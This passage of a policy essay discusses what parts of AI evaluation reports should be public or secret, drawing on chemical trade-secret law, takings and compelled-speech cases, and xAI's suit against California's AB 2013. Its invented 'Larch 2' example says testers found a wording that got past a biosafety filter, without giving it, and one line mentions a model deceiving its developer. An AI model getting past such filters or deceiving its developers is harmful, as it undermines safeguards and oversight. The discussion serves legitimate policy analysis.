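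If the training data included the test questions, a model may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The evaluation should therefore state whether the developer checked for this and what it found, but it need not reveal the rest of the training data.

### Three reasons for secrecy

Commercial secrecy keeps information from competitors. A developer may spend a year finding a better mixture of training data that a rival could copy in weeks. Such a secret usually loses its value as competitors catch up, and the developer is free to disclose it at any time.

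Protecting a test means keeping its questions out of training data. Even the developer's own training staff should not see the questions. The test may belong to an outside laboratory that uses the same questions for several developers. Once the owner retires the test, publishing the questions lets other researchers check the old results.

Public safety is a reason to keep information from attackers. Working instructions for growing a dangerous virus are harmful no matter who publishes them, so the developer should not be free to release them. They may be just as dangerous in ten years.

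| Part of an evaluation report | Main reason for secrecy | What the public should see |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Usually none. Public safety can justify a delay if the result points to a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed | The scores, with a comparison such as human performance |
| Method | Protection of the test, and occasionally commercial | Enough to judge the result, including the tools, the number of attempts and the grading |
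| Test questions | Protection of the test, and public safety if they concern weapons | A harmless sample, and any other safe questions once the owner retires the test |
| Model version tested | Commercial, but only before release | The exact version, or a code number before release |
| Training details | Commercial | Only facts on which the result depends |
| Instructions that could help an attacker | Public safety | A statement that the developer has withheld them |

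A single rule would suit some of these parts badly. Section 14's ten years of protection would outlast the commercial life of most AI models. But under the same rule, attack instructions could become public because someone forgot to file a renewal. EPA can release a trade secret when necessary to protect people from a chemical. An AI agency could sensibly use such a power to publish a hidden test score, but using it to publish a recipe for a virus would put people in danger.

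The reviewers also need different skills. An agency lawyer can judge whether a training method is still a secret, but it takes a biologist to judge whether a paragraph would help someone make a weapon.

A developer could also use public safety as a pretext for hiding an embarrassing result, much as one chemical company used a confidentiality claim to avoid public concern. The AI developer's redaction would be easier to defend, since outsiders can't check the danger without seeing the redacted text. Developers should therefore give a separate reason for each redaction, and someone independent of the developer should be able to read the full text.

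Developers can reasonably object that every extra copy of a dangerous document increases the risk of theft. They may also doubt that a small state office can protect it as well as they can. The state could instead let officials read the most dangerous parts on the developer's premises, as Illinois allows for auditors. Officials could then check a redaction without the state keeping a copy. Lawyers for chemical companies have proposed reading rooms for similar reasons.

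### An invented evaluation report

Suppose a developer tests a model called Larch 2 before releasing it. Twenty people with no training in biology use the model, with its safeguards off, to plan how to produce a dangerous virus. On average, they score 68 out of 100, twenty similar people with only a search engine score 31, and ten specialists score 74. An outside laboratory wrote the test's 12 problems and uses them for other developers too.

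The report also states that the developer bought 40,000 laboratory protocols to train the model and names the supplier. After the test, the developer added a filter to block dangerous questions, but its testers found a wording that got past the filter in 6 of 50 attempts. An appendix contains the model's three best answers in full.

The developer wants to publish only one sentence saying that it assessed biological risk and found it acceptable with safeguards. Under current state laws, it could publish a summary of the assessment and its results, and redact whatever it considered necessary.

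Under the sorting above, the scores, the number of participants and the exact version would be public. The 12 problems would stay secret to protect the test, and some might have to stay secret even after the laboratory retired the test, because they could suggest how to proceed. The supplier's name and the number of protocols are commercial secrets. The appendix should never be public, though the agency's biologists would need to read it to check the grading.

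Findings about the filter are the hardest to classify as public or confidential. The wording that gets past the filter would give attackers a working method, so it should stay secret at least until the developer has fixed the problem. Other developers should be told sooner, because the same wording may work on their models. The failure rate is less dangerous to publish, since attackers already assume that filters sometimes fail, and customers need it to judge the safeguards.

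The public version could then read:

> Twenty people without training in biology used Larch 2, build 2.0.7, with its safeguards off to plan the production of a dangerous virus, and scored an average of 68 out of 100. Twenty people using only a search engine scored 31, and ten specialists scored 74. An outside laboratory wrote the 12 problems, and the developer found none of them in the training data. In build 2.1.0, which is on sale, testers got past the new filter in 6 of 50 attempts. This summary omits the problems to protect the test and public safety, the model's answers and the wording that defeated the filter to protect public safety, and the source of some training data because it is a trade secret.

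A developer might object that publishing this text would advertise Larch 2 to anyone who wants to make a virus. That is a good reason to delay publication until the filter works better, or to delay the model's release, but a weak reason for permanent secrecy. People who live with the risk have an interest in knowing about it, and other laboratories could not check whether the developer's judgment of "acceptable" was reasonable without seeing the text.

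Rivals would also learn from the scores that a model can perform nearly as well as a specialist, which may encourage them to try the same. But they would not learn how the developer did it, and they could test Larch 2 themselves once it was on sale.

### What corresponds to the chemical's name

Without the first line, the public version would describe what "a frontier model" can do, which would be about as useful as a study showing that "a halogenated solvent" damages rats' livers. A hospital that uses Larch 2 could not tell whether the result was about the software it uses, and a researcher could not repeat the test.

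A report has to give the model's name, its version and the test settings to identify an AI system as precisely as a chemical name identifies a molecule. Developers often change a model without changing its name, and the same model can behave very differently with its safeguards off, with internet access or with more time to work on a problem.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new model's release date and a summary of its risk assessments. It does not clearly require the developer to identify the version it tested, which is not on the list of required contents. The assessment could therefore describe an early version that behaved differently from the one on sale. The states' anonymous annual summaries will be even less specific, so a reader might learn that a model had deceived its developer but not which model it was.

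A version number needs less secrecy than a chemical's name, because "build 2.0.7" reveals nothing about how the developer trained the model. The main exception is an unreleased model, whose existence may itself be valuable information. As with TSCA's unique identifiers, the agency could give an unreleased version a code number, use it on every report about that version and link it to the real name on the day of release.

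EPA lets companies keep their names out of published studies, but this would not work for AI evaluations. Only one developer makes the model Larch 2, so naming the model would also identify the company.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto had given EPA test data on its pesticides, and a 1978 law allowed EPA to publish data on the pesticides' safety.

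The outcome depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed protection for trade secrets, so publishing secrets submitted in those years could be a taking. Publishing data submitted before 1972 was not a taking, because there had been no such guarantee. Nor was publishing data submitted after 1978, because Monsanto knew by then that EPA might publish them and submitted them anyway in return for permission to sell its pesticides.

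The Court also reasoned that there is no taking of a trade secret when published data reveal a product's harmful side effects and sales fall. The company loses money because customers value the product less, not because it has lost an advantage over its competitors. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer whose customers leave after reading a poor safety result.

Legislatures should therefore settle the rules on disclosure before governments collect the information. If officials promise developers secrecy under the voluntary framework and a later law makes their submissions public, the government might owe them compensation. Developers could make a similar claim over reports that were exempt from public records laws when they sent them to the states.

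*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) shows that a state can go too far in requiring disclosure. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand in order of weight, and could publish the lists if this might reduce risks to public health. The federal appeals court in Boston struck down the requirement as an unconstitutional taking. According to the lead opinion, publication would destroy the value of the recipes, and the companies received only the right to keep selling a legal product, which was not comparable to a pesticide registration.

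AI developers can argue that they are in the same position as the tobacco companies, since no American law requires a licence to sell a model. New York and Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement before operating there, but a court might not regard permission to operate as much of a benefit. The argument is strongest for training details, which resemble a recipe, and weaker for test results, which describe what the finished product does.

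A recent ruling on drug prices was more favourable to disclosure. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report information about prices and costs, and can publish even trade secrets if the public interest requires it. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed a lower court's decision against the law. According to FindLaw, the court weighed what the companies could reasonably expect when they invested, the economic effect of disclosure and the character of the government's action.

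The property law blog inversecondemnation points out that Oregon had not yet disclosed any trade secrets, so the judges had no actual loss to assess. PhRMA (2026), the drug makers' trade association, asked the Supreme Court to review the case, objecting that the ruling would prevent manufacturers from ever claiming compensation for the loss of a trade secret. AI developers could also argue that the ruling does not apply to them, because governments have regulated drugs closely for decades and have only begun to regulate AI models.

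### Compelled speech and xAI's lawsuit

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are most lenient when a law requires a business to state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its products. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), such a law must be reasonably related to a substantial government interest and must not unduly burden the company. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to other regulations of commercial speech. Strict scrutiny, the hardest test to meet, requires a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it.

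A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI is now testing these rules. California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as its sources, size and copyright status. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is too vague.

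Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as finding that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", which was not enough to suspend the law. He criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force, and a ruling on this appeal would decide only whether to suspend it while the case continues.

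xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. This is plausible, because choosing good data is expensive and a competitor could save money by copying the choice. The company also has a point about vagueness. The law calls for a high-level summary but doesn't specify how detailed each topic must be, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer at the hearing where the state's power to demand information ends.

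California replies that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. In a brief filed for itself and 28 scholars and civil society groups, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compares the summaries to ingredient labels. People may want to know whether a model learned from personal information before they ask it for advice, and financial advisers may need to know whether a tool is too opaque for them to meet their duties to clients. The nonprofit also points out that developers write the summaries themselves and can add any context they like.

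The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* quotes a lawyer who objects to AI companies "deciding what the public gets to know about them." Not every civil liberties group has favoured disclosure laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024), for example, supported the social media company X's challenge to another Californian reporting law.

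So far, AB 2013 seems to have revealed little. xAI's published summary names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, which would be of little help to a rival or to most users. Requiring more detail would make the summaries more useful but also strengthen xAI's claim that the law exposes trade secrets. The comparison with ingredients can also help xAI, because the tobacco companies won the right to keep their ingredients secret.

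Evaluation results avoid much of this difficulty because they describe how a product performs. But requiring companies to report them could still compel companies to express opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit sided with X over a law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech, because the law would have made them express views on politically disputed subjects. A year earlier, in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta*, the court had rejected a compulsory cancer warning for glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about whether it caused cancer.

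A developer could make the same objection if a law required it to announce that its model poses a catastrophic risk, since experts disagree about such risks. It would have weaker grounds for refusing to publish that 20 people using Larch 2 scored 68 out of 100. A law would be easier to defend in court if it required developers to publish the score, the method and the model version, and let them add their own interpretation.
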